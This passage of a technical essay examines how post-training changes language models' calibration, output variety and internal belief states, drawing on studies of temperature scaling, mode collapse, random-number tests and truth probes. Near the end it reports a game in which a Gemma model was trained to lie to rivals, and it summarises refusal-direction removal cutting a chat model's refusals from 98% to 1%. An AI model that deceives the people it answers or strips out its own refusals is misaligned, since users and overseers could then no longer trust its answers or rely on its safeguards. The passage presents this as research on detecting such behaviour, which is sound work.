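The credence is harder to recover if the reward also depends on something else, such as how much raters like an answer's style or optimism. At β = 0.1, an answer with a credence of 60% and a reward bonus of about 0.24 for these qualities gets the same 99% probability as an answer with a credence of 70% and no bonus. If the size of the bonus varies from question to question, nobody can tell from the output alone which case applies.

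Training without a penalty can erase the difference altogether, as with the coin caller who always says "heads" at any credence above one half.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Rewards for correctness also discourage a model from admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this for any grading scheme that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, so developers who optimise models for such tests encourage confident guesses.

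Reward models can have a similar bias. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a study of how models express uncertainty, found that an open reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.0 and hedged answers an average of −1.9.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1−t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the model's chance of being right exceeds t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. By answering, a model with an 80% chance of being right would lose 1 point on average, and one with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

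"Why Language Models Hallucinate" assumes that the test-taker has beliefs about the answer, and explains why good test-taking conceals them. In one of its examples, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. None of the replies expressed doubt, but the variation between them still showed that the model was unsure.

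Some loss of calibration is desirable. A base model that has never seen a person's birthday can spread its probability over the whole year and still be a calibrated forecaster of text that states birthdays, but the date it produces will nearly always be wrong. A chat model that always replies "I don't know" avoids this mistake but forecasts that text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues, who measure calibration by comparing a model's distribution with that of text, prove more generally that a model must be miscalibrated if it avoids errors on facts it couldn't have learned. By that measure, a model can become less calibrated by becoming more honest about what it doesn't know.

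### Repairing the numbers

The formula for a right-or-wrong reward also suggests why a single temperature worked so well for Kadavath and colleagues. For credences near one half, the training multiplies the log-odds by about 1 + 1/(2β), and a temperature of that size undoes it. A temperature of 2.5 corresponds to a β of one third:

| Original credence | After training at β = 1/3 | After a temperature of 2.5 |
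|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 70% | 89% | 69% |
| 80% | 96% | 78% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 86% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 95% |

The repair is nearly exact for moderate credences and slightly overcorrects high ones. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's chat model was trained with a reward this simple, so the match illustrates how the repair could work but doesn't establish that it worked this way.

A single temperature is often not enough to correct a model's calibration after RLHF. According to *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), RLHF can shift calibration by different amounts in different cases. The paper's method predicts a separate temperature for each token and improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

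More training can also repair calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from a Qwen3 chat model already trained with reinforcement learning, and trained copies on the same questions using SFT, DPO and further reinforcement learning. SFT restored good calibration, while further reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy.

Whether reinforcement learning harms calibration depends on the reward as well as the algorithm. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used no human labels and rewarded a model according to how decisively its token probabilities favoured its answer. This improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

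Successfully recalibrating a chat model doesn't prove that it kept the credences it had before post-training. Researchers normally need questions with known answers to choose a temperature, and SFT on correct answers can teach a model afresh how reliable it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a method by Luo and colleagues (2025) that uses the base model's confidence to guide the correction. The corrected probabilities may then come more from the base model than from anything the chat model retained. A researcher could even recalibrate a model that gives every answer 100% by assigning its overall accuracy to every answer instead.

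### Whether the information is still there

A better test of lost information is whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain, it depends only on the order of the confidences. Changing the temperature preserves that order in a choice between two answers, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged, as does any other correction that preserves the order.

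Suppose a base model has 70% credence in each of its answers to 600 hard questions and 90% in each of its answers to 400 easier ones, and is right exactly that often. The table compares the base model with two chat models trained on correctness, one with a penalty and one without.

| Model | Hard questions | Easier questions | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 90% | 0 | 0.64 |
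| Chat model, β = 0.1 | 99.2% | 99.996% | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Chat model, no penalty | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.50 |

Calibration error alone does not distinguish the two chat models. It is practically the same for both, but the first still ranks the questions exactly as the base model did, while the second's output no longer contains that ranking.

Estimating confidence from sampled replies can also hide the ranking, making a chat model look less informed than it is. If the first chat model were sampled 50 times per question, all 50 replies would agree on about two thirds of the hard questions and almost all of the easier ones. The AUROC would fall from 0.64 to about 0.55, although the model's exact probabilities would still contain the full ranking.

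The available results suggest that even when post-training makes a model's probabilities inaccurate, it usually preserves much of their ranking, so they still reflect something about how likely each answer is to be right. A 2025 study by Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, cited by Nakkiran and colleagues, found that chat models' probabilities are miscalibrated but still predict which multiple-choice answers are right. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the AUROC after further reinforcement learning was 0.809, about as good as before.

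An AUROC can remain high even if some credences have changed. Most question sets mix easy and hard questions, and a model can rank the easy ones above the hard ones while losing finer distinctions, such as the one between 70% and 80%. A low AUROC wouldn't show that the network has stopped distinguishing hard questions from easier ones, because it describes only the output, and the network may still contain a state that separates them.

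## What the loss of variety shows

Training that rewards right answers can make a chat model more confident in an answer. But if a model asked for a random number gives the same one nearly every time, its probabilities have moved for some other reason, because no number is more correct than another.

### A favourite number

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus asked two OpenAI models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more on 97 than on other numbers. The bias persisted when the prompt said the number came from rolling a fair die. It largely disappeared when the prompt imitated a Python session that printed a random number, so the model could still produce a roughly flat distribution in some contexts.

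Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. text-davinci-002 nearly always replied to "Are bugs real?" that there was no one answer. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the replies soon became incoherent. janus inferred that training had done more than sharpen the distribution, because a higher temperature would have reversed sharpening alone.

In a correction, janus acknowledged that RLHF was not the cause. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned this model on highly rated replies. A follow-up tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found no collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, the base model's output was not consistently more varied than either post-trained model's. That base model, davinci, was also the wrong baseline, because OpenAI had built both post-trained models from a different one, code-davinci-002. These early tests showed that a post-trained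 model can collapse, but not which part of its training was responsible.

### How narrow the exact optimum is

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even perfect KL-penalised training can remove almost all variety. Suppose two replies are equally likely under the reference model and β is 0.001, a value they describe as common. A reward gap of 0.1 then makes the better reply e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely as the other. The optimal policy would keep the two probabilities within a factor of two of each other only if the rewards differed by no more than 0.0007, and a reward model will seldom score two replies that closely.

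When the better-rewarded reply starts out less likely, β determines which reply is more likely at the optimum. In one of the paper's examples, a reply with a reward of 0.75 has a reference probability of 1.7%, and a reply with a reward of 1 has 0.26%. At a β of 0.15, the lower-reward reply is still more likely, by about 1.3 to 1. At 0.10, the higher-reward reply is more likely by 1.8 to 1, and at 0.01 by about ten billion to 1. The optimum is varied only when β is close to 0.13, where the two replies are equally likely.

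The loss of variety is therefore no evidence against the conditioning view where rewards differ.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix that changes the reward. Training picks one good reply as an anchor, usually the most likely of those that score above a threshold. Every other good reply gets the anchor's reward plus β times the logarithm of the anchor's probability divided by its own, both under the reference model. In the earlier example about Australia, the reference model writes "It's Canberra" with probability 42% and "Canberra" with 28%. With β at 0.25, the second reply's reward rises from 1 to 1.10. This exactly offsets its lower starting probability, so the optimal policy gives each reply just under 50%.

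They tested the repair on a chat task with Qwen3-1.7B, counting how many of ten replies to a prompt were distinct in content. The average was 4.0 for both the starting model and ordinary GRPO, and 4.1 or 4.6 for the repaired training, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the larger gain suggests a real difference. Scores from a second reward model, not used in training, were 1.32 with GRPO and 1.45 and 1.60 with the two versions of the repaired training.

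More variety does not make a probability a better credence. In the earlier example where the reward ignores which team a reply names, the repair treats all sufficiently good replies as equally desirable. It would therefore change the home team's share from 60% to 50%, and the share would no longer reflect the model's forecast.

### Equal rewards as a test

When rewards are equal, the conditioned distribution must keep the reference model's odds, so this case separates the views better. GX-Chen and colleagues came close to it by training Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. The reward was 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several values of β and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving a single answer. In most of these, the answer was 1, which the starting model favoured, and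 in the rest it was 2.

The runs that ended on 2 reversed the starting model's preference, which cannot happen at the optimum for any value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues' theory explains only why training would not make the odds more even, though they present the result as support for it. The near-total loss of one answer shows that training did not reach the optimum. With the repaired reward, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often.

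In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) attribute the collapse to the drift that separated methods A and B in the earlier example without a penalty, where training reinforces the likelier of two equally good outcomes more strongly. Their claim that collapse is inevitable even with a KL penalty is too strong, because the penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum keeps the reference model's odds between equally good outcomes. But a weak penalty may fail to bring training back to that optimum, because once a model has almost stopped writing "2", training rarely samples it and so does little to raise its probability again.

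Their fix divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. In the idealised version, training then converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards. On a small grid with several equally good destinations, the method recovered all of them, while GRPO concentrated on one.

This second repair is a small change to the reward, but it can turn the model's probabilities back into forecasts. Suppose a model is trained to call a coin that lands heads 67% of the time. The expected reward is 2/3 for calling heads and 1/3 for calling tails, so training with the rescaled reward would settle on calling heads 67% of the time instead of always. In this case, the expected update to each answer's score is the true frequency minus the model's probability, which is exactly the update that log loss gives.

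### Random numbers in fifteen pairs of models

Larger tests in which models pick random numbers avoid janus's mismatched baseline. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared the base and post-trained versions of 15 open models. Earlier studies had counted sampled replies, but Ansari calculated the exact probability of every integer by adding up the probabilities of the usual token sequences that spell it, each followed by a stop token.

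The measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities two distributions give each outcome. It equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For integers from 1 to 30, the distance from the uniform distribution ranges from 0, for a model that gives every number equally often, to 0.967, for a model that always gives the same number.

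All 15 models became less uniform after post-training. Gemma-3-4b went from 0.135 to 0.966, with practically all its probability on 17, a number its base version had given slightly less than an equal share. The smallest increase was in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260. Post-trained models also gave round numbers much less probability. Over the same range, base models gave 10 and 20 about 1.12 times their equal share at the median, while post-trained models gave them 0.06 times.

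Post-training also changed the most likely number in 12 of the 15 models. In the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, the most likely number was 17, with a probability of 18%. The post-trained version gave 15 a probability of 99.3% and 17 about 0.03%. The odds of 15 over 17 rose from at most even to about 3,000 to 1. If KL-penalised training alone had caused this, the reward for 15 would have had to exceed the reward for 17 by at least 8β. At a β of 0.001, that is a gap of 0.008, which could easily arise by accident in a reward model. At a β of 0.1, the gap is 0.8, which would mean that raters preferred 15 to 17 about 69% of the time.

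These odds don't by themselves refute the conditioning view. The SFT model that usually serves as the reference may already give its highest probability to a different number than the base model does. Ansari also used slightly different formats, giving the base models two worked examples and the post-trained models a chat template. The test does rule out the simplest claim, that a chat model keeps its base model's odds wherever an ideal judge would be indifferent.

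A request for a random number may never have occurred in training, in which case no reward applied to it and the theorem doesn't cover it. Most training prompts have a few good answers and many bad ones, and the network may have learned from them to concentrate its probability on a few answers whatever the prompt. Ansari similarly describes tuning as concentrating probability on a target that varies from model to model. This tendency would fit the view of the chat model as a policy, but supervised fine-tuning on replies with little variety could also produce it.

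### Raters' taste for typical text

Unequal rewards could come from the raters. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues found in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that raters tend to prefer replies to which a base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct replies. A reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would give those replies higher rewards too, and collecting more ratings would not remove the difference.

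The theorem shows that even a slight preference for replies that are likely under the reference model can have a large effect. Suppose this preference adds α·log π₀(x) to the reward of reply x, where π₀ is the reference model. The optimal policy then raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β, reweights the results by the rest of the reward, and normalizes them. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.01, the power is 6. If two replies are otherwise equally good and have reference probabilities of 60% and 40%, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 92% and 8%.

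In this case, the chat model's probabilities would still rank equally good replies in the same order as the reference model's, and someone who knew α and β could recover the original probabilities. But this mechanism can only strengthen existing favourites, so it can't fully explain the results for random numbers, where the favourite changed in 12 of Ansari's 15 models. It is a more plausible explanation for jokes and stories, where raters have a reason to find one reply more familiar than another.

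Zhang and colleagues also proposed a way around the problem, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, a user asks for five jokes with their probabilities, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities may contribute little, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for many answers, and sometimes worse. When generating up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the acceptable answers if asked for all of them, and 87% if asked for answers with probabilities.

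### Variety lost by imitation

Much of the collapse can happen before training uses any reward. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced it through three versions of the open model OLMo 3. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

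| Version of OLMo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think model learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the variety. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with automatic checks and kept nearly all of the base model's variety. OLMo 3's recipe for the final stage has no KL penalty, so a missing penalty does not always cause a general collapse. Reinforcement learning can still reduce variety on particular tasks. On grade-school mathematics, it reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

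The Think model's large loss of variety occurred during training with log loss. A model that accurately forecasts the replies of two teachers will be about as repetitive as they are. Its probabilities could still be forecasts, but of a much narrower kind of text than the base model's. The loss of variety could then be explained without conditioning on approval or choosing for reward.

Other studies differ on how SFT affects variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that SFT can make output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. These results are compatible if the variety of the training examples matters more than which method is used. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also reports that Hamilton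 and Mimno traced an open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes, which any training for correctness should remove. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this part by comparing only correct replies, and found that 38% of the loss remained on a programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. If post-training had merely conditioned the base model on success, the relative probabilities of its correct replies would have stayed the same. The remaining loss therefore needs another explanation, such as the teachers' narrower range.

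### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A chat model that always gives the same answer may still have information about the alternatives. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) test this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked models to choose between options with stated probabilities and repeated each request 200 times. The five targets were a 70/30 choice between A and B, a fair coin, and three distributions over the numbers 1 to 5. The table shows each model's average total variation distance from the targets and how many of the five it missed by more than 0.2.

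| Model | Base: distance | Base: missed | Post-trained: distance | Post-trained: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 2 | 0.34 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.45 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 2 | 0.54 | 5 |

The base models were also unreliable samplers, and each missed both uneven distributions over five numbers. Llama came closer to the 70/30 split after post-training, with its distance from that target falling from 0.15 to 0.02. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, which is further evidence that imitation can reduce variety.

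In OLMo-2, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. The stages build on one another, so these figures don't show what each would do alone. Further training does not always increase the distance. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on trillions of extra tokens without instruction tuning, had a distance of 0.168, slightly lower than its base model's 0.203.

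The base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the post-trained models saw none, which might explain part of the gap. To rule this out, Jang and colleagues kept the base model's prompt and changed only its weights, adding varying amounts of the difference between the post-trained and base weights. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 1.25 times the difference.

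GPT-4o described the targets much more accurately than it matched them one answer at a time. When it gave one answer per call, its average distance from the targets was 0.52. Telling it about its bias, showing it examples or asking it to reason step by step left the distance at 0.43 or more. The distance fell to 0.03 when it listed 20 answers in one reply or stated the probabilities. For the 70/30 target, the model's score for A exceeded its score for B by 14.75, which corresponds to odds of about 2.5 million to 1. Reading these odds as the model's view of the right proportions would be a serious mistake, since it stated the proportions correctly in words.

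This part of the experiment is weak evidence that knowledge survives post-training, because the model could copy the target from the prompt. The survey experiment is more informative. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from polls of Americans and asked GPT-4o to answer each one as 100 different people, described by their race, sex, age, education, income and party. People who share these traits can still disagree, yet in repeated tests 57% of the simulated people gave the same answer to a question in all 50 attempts. The pooled answers had a distance of 0.46 from the real results. GPT-4o came closer, with a distance of 0.22, when it was asked once to estimate how the public would answer, although that prompt did not contain the results.

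GPT-4o's simulated answers were no more accurate on questions where it described public opinion accurately, so ignorance of public opinion does not explain the poor sampling. But the accurate descriptions may come from poll results the model remembers from articles, rather than from the probabilities that a base model would have used to simulate a respondent.

The lists of 20 answers were not independent draws either. For each target, the model produced nearly the same sequence every time, such as alternating heads and tails for a fair coin. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list with only one answer, the model failed as badly as before. In the longer lists, the model was stating the distribution by writing a sequence with the right proportions.

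Varying the prompt brought out some of the missing variety. Jang and colleagues shuffled the order of the survey options and rephrased the questions, which reduced the distance from the real results from 0.46 to 0.36. In two open models, the pooled answers also moved towards the distribution that the model described when asked. Jang and colleagues leave the cause open. One possible explanation is that a model picks the likeliest answer even when its lead is small, and rewording the question can change which answer that is only if the leading answers are close.

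In repeats of the main tests, five other post-trained models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all described the targets almost perfectly but missed by more than 0.2 in 21 of 25 attempts to sample from them. The size of the problem varied widely between models. Asked 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always gave 47, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up only 11% of the time. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also found that most of the models it tested, which include Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, favoured option C even when the labels carried no meaning.

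The Llama model is the only one whose descriptions can be compared before and after post-training. The average distance of its lists from the targets fell from about 0.08 in the base model to 0.06 in the post-trained one, while its sampling got worse. Post-training removed information about uncertainty from the frequencies of the model's replies but left it available in their content, much as in Christiano's example of a model that always answers "Probably".

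Prompting can't always recover the alternatives a model has stopped producing. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with five versions of RLVR, two of which penalized moving away from the reference model. After a long period of improvement, accuracy suddenly dropped in all five. Prompts designed to elicit different ways of solving a problem became less and less effective, which suggests that the models had lost the other methods rather than just stopped choosing them.

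## Whether belief states survive inside the trained model

When no prompt can bring back the answers a model has stopped giving, the information behind them may be gone, or it may still be in the network without affecting what the model writes. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know the correct belief state, which nobody can calculate for ordinary text. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li and colleagues therefore use artificial sequences whose belief states they can compute exactly. They train small networks first to predict these sequences and then to earn reward.

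### A reward that depends on part of the belief state

In the main experiment, the process that generates the sequence has two hidden variables, a task variable and a nuisance variable, which change independently and have three values each. Each token combines a noisy signal of the task variable (say 1, 2 or 3) with a noisy signal of the nuisance variable (a or b), giving six tokens, from 1a to 3b. Four-layer transformers learned to predict these sequences almost perfectly, and linear probes could read the belief state from their activations.

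In post-training, the network sees a query marker and has to name a token. It earns 1 if the token's number matches the task variable and 0 otherwise, so 2a and 2b always earn the same. The expected reward of either one is

P(task = 2) = Σ P(task = 2, nuisance = f)

with the sum running over the three values of f. The network can therefore change its mind about the nuisance variable in any way that leaves these totals alone, and no expected reward will change. Li and colleagues call the set of such changes the reward-null kernel. A base model still has to keep track of this part of the belief state, because it must forecast whether the next token will contain an a or a b.

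Some of the ignored part doesn't affect even that forecast. The first nuisance value nearly always produces an *a*, the second nearly always produces a *b*, and the third produces either with equal probability. An observer who is certain of the third value assigns *a* a probability of 50%, and so does an observer who considers the first two values equally likely. If an *a* then appears, the first observer still assigns 50% to another *a*, while the second assigns it more than 80%. The two observers' beliefs differ in what Li and colleagues call the next-token-invisible component. The rest of the ignored part does affect the next-token forecast.

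### Present, used, or merely small

For this ignored information, Li and colleagues measure three quantities and divide each by its value in the base model:

- R is how accurately a linear probe can decode the information from the activations.
- U is how strongly the network's decisions respond to it.
- A is the share of the activations' variance that it accounts for.

They measure U without a probe, by comparing pairs of sequences that they call twins. Twins have the same task symbols in the same order but different nuisance symbols, so a correct observer has the same beliefs about the task variable after either one. If the network's probabilities for 2a and 2b differ between the twins, the nuisance symbols must have caused the difference. U is the average size of this difference, in log-probabilities, over thousands of pairs.

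If R falls, training has erased the information. If R holds up but U falls, the information is still there, but training has made the model's decisions depend on it less. If both hold up and only A falls, training has rescaled the information, so that it accounts for a smaller share of the variance in activations but affects decisions as much as before. Li and colleagues demonstrated this last case by shrinking the relevant activations of a trained network to a tenth of their size and adjusting the next step to compensate. The share of variance changed by a factor of between 20 and 100, while the probe's accuracy and the network's decisions stayed the same. A researcher therefore can't conclude that a chat model has lost information just because its activations have become less varied.

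### What each kind of training did

The table gives the results of the main experiment, scaled so that the base model's value is 1. The last two rows come from much longer runs with strong weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step.

| Training | Visible part decodable (R) | Invisible part decodable (R) | Used in decisions (U) | Share of variance (A) |
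|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning at β = 0.04, or DPO | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| SFT | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| SFT, long run with weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Reinforcement learning at β = 0.04, long run with weight decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

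The SFT network and the one trained at β = 1 earned nearly the same reward (0.693 and 0.691), so success at the task doesn't explain why only the SFT network stopped using the information. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the base model's odds between equally good answers, here 2a and 2b, and those odds depend on the network's belief about the nuisance variable. In SFT, the network learns from the examples how to choose between them. The writer of the examples in this experiment chose without regard to the nuisance symbols, so the network learned to do the same.

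The SFT network still used the information to some extent. When Li and colleagues compared its ordinary next-token forecasts after twin sequences, the forecasts responded at 56% of the base model's strength, while its decisions responded at 15%. A network's forecasts can therefore depend on a belief that has little effect on its decisions.

Without a penalty, the networks in the main experiment settled on one token for each number, mostly regardless of the nuisance symbols. The token they settled on was the one the base model had preferred on average in only five of nine cases, although both tokens always earned the same. This is a controlled version of the changed favourites in the random-number tests, and here unequal rewards can't be the cause. It also counts against the idea that training without a penalty finds the optimal policy closest to the starting model, since that policy would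 have kept the original odds. (U stays above one half in these runs because it compares log-probabilities, so a preference that moves between 99% and 99.9% still counts as a response.)

With GRPO, the change from keeping the odds to losing them came at a β between 0.003 and 0.02. Published recipes that include a penalty fall on both sides of this range. DeepSeekMath was trained with 0.04 and DeepSeek R1 with 0.001.

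Complete erasure required much more pressure. In the long SFT run with weight decay, the decodability of the invisible part was 0.69 of the base model's after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 after 50,000. In the same network, the decodability of the part that the next token depends on was still 0.90. Li and colleagues ran only one network per condition for this test, but the pattern is clear. Training erased information that was needed for neither the reward nor next-token prediction, and only when weight decay was steadily shrinking the weights.

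A reward can also preserve information that it doesn't directly depend on. In another version of the experiment, a network had to know the nuisance variable to interpret later signs of the task variable. Recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from token to token, kept using the nuisance belief in this version under every kind of training. When the two variables were independent, SFT reduced a recurrent network's use of the invisible part in its own updates to 1% of the base model's, though a probe could still decode about half of it.

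### The same tests in Qwen models

Li and colleagues then tested three pairs of released base and post-trained models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. They gave each model a long sequence from a hidden process it had never seen and used probes to try to recover the belief state. Post-training changed the probes' best score by at most 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the invisible component, the change was at most 0.06, apart from three exceptions in the smallest model. The effective number of dimensions in the later layers fell by 12% to 19%, but these assistants still infer hidden states from a prompt about as well as their base models do.

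In a second experiment, Li and colleagues changed the training. They showed two Qwen base models sequences like those in the main experiment, written with an alphabet of six letters, and used GRPO to train the models to name a letter from the right class. When the penalty weight β was 0.3 or more, the models' preferences between equally rewarded letters returned to the base model's within 1,000 steps. At 0.04, the preferences first overshot the base model's by a factor of six to nine in log-odds. In the one run that the researchers continued, the preferences returned to the base model's between steps 4,000 and 10,000. Without a penalty, training amplified the log-odds by a factor of ten to twenty.

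If the base model prefers a letter by 60% to 40%, an amplification of ten raises the 60% to 98%, and an amplification of twenty raises it to 99.97%. Nothing in the reward justified either change. But the preference still depended on what the model had inferred from the sequence, and none of these runs collapsed onto a fixed letter as the small transformers had done. A base preference of 70% would still end up above one of 60%, so the output would preserve the order of the model's credences but make the probabilities far too extreme. Li and colleagues can't explain why language models and small transformers go in opposite directions.

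These results come from artificial sequences and from models of a single family with at most 4 billion parameters. Unlike an assistant's reply, each decision was one token long and didn't affect what the network saw next. The probes were linear, so they would have missed information that survived in a more complicated form. The size of the effects in ordinary post-training is unknown.

### Truth and knowledge from base to chat models

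Researchers studying natural language can't compute the correct belief state, but they can test whether a representation found in the base model still works in the chat model. Du did this for simple facts in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using causal tracing. The model first processes a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and then a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". The researchers replace the activations at one layer and token of the second run with those from the first, and record whether the model's answer moves from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Repeating this at every layer and token produces a map of where the activations affect the answer. For Llama, the base and chat models' maps had a correlation of at least 0.98 on each of the seven sets of statements.

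Activations from the base model also worked when the researchers transplanted them into the chat model, but activations from the chat model often failed in the base model. Post-training had kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

The tests for truth were stricter. A probe fitted only to the base model classified statements in the chat model with 81% to 99% accuracy, depending on the subject, and its accuracy was always within four percentage points of that of a probe fitted to the chat model. Adding the base model's truth direction to the chat model's activations also switched its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as adding the chat model's own direction. The chat model's answers therefore respond to the representation that the probe found in the base model.

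The same method can also detect differences between base and chat models. Both have an internal direction linked to refusing harmful requests. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, but removing the direction found in its base model left them at 95%. The transfer of the truth direction therefore does not just reflect a general similarity between the two networks.

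The probes did not create the truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) fitted several kinds of simple probe to Llama-3.1-8B and to a copy with random weights. The probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in the pretrained model, but barely better than chance in the random copy.

These findings cover only statements that are plainly true or false, so they leave open whether finer-grained credences survive. The truth direction also varies with the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the direction fitted to bare factual statements was almost unrelated to the one fitted after the prompt asked the model to judge whether the statement was correct. Du gave the base and chat models prompts with the same four worked examples, so Du's result shows that they share a representation in that setting, but not that either has a single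 truth signal across prompts, as Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion would require.

### When a probe fails, and when it succeeds too easily

When a probe stops working after further training, the model may still encode the same information in a different direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) studied a model's internal distinction between reasoning and recalling facts. The distinction could still be decoded after GRPO, but the average cosine similarity between its old and new directions was about 0.45, where 1 would mean no change. In the small networks of Li and colleagues, training with a penalty rotated the relevant directions by 20 to 77 degrees. Probes fitted before that training failed, but probes fitted afterward showed that the information was intact.

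*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares a probe fitted to the base model with probes refitted at each stage of training. The probes decode facts that a prompt has just supplied, such as which task belongs to which person. During GRPO training of an OLMo model on code, the base-model probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 71%. The refitted probes' accuracy fell to 79%, so refitting removed about half of the apparent loss.

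Fitting a new truth probe carries a different risk, because the probe may learn to detect the rewarded answer instead of the true one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model is rewarded for telling an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. If researchers fit the probe only to conversations with allies, the true value and the rewarded answer are always the same, so they can't tell which one the probe has learned.

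With a Gemma model that had learned to lie to every rival, such a probe ranked the rival conversations almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the network had lost or hidden the truth. The experiment shows only that the information was there, because the second probe had more examples to learn from and may have been detecting a copy of the value from the prompt.

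When a probe finds a right answer that the model doesn't give, the belief may still be present in the model's exact output probabilities. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which the right answer is either 0 or 1. The network always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and gives answer 1 a score of −1 when that answer is right and −2 when it is wrong, so it always answers 0. A probe of its activations could identify the right answer every time, but this wouldn't show that the network hides what it knows, because the scores also reveal the right answer. When Ravulapalli and Chadha compared activations and scores in a 1.4-billion-parameter base model, they found no sign that the final activations contained more information about the right answer than the scores did.

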